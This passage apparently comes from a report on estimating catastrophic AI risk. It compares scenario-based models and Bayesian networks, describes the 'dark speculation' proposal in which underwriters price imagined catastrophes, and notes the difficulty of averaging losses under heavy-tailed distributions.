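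Jackson and colleagues compare two methods that start from causes instead, although both deal mainly with misuse. In scenario-based models, experts estimate how often a chain of events begins, the chance that each step succeeds and the harm at the end. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of losses. Bayesian networks map how the causes affect one another and update the probabilities when new evidence arrives, but the standard kind cannot represent feedback loops. Both methods have trouble with dependence between causes. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat the parameters as independent. Wrongly assuming independence can also make a nuclear safety assessment far too optimistic.

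Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation", in which one team writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have not happened and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. The teams would repeat this regularly and publish the results. A US government programme for terrorism insurance already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary bombing in Atlanta, described down to the street corner and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues' AI scenarios are also attacks, but a team could describe an accident in the same detail. Carpenter and colleagues assume in their mathematics that the average loss is finite, which is false for a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1 or less and no ceiling. Underwriters who suspect such a tail could still estimate the chance of a loss exceeding $1 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion, because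 those probabilities are defined even when the average is infinite.
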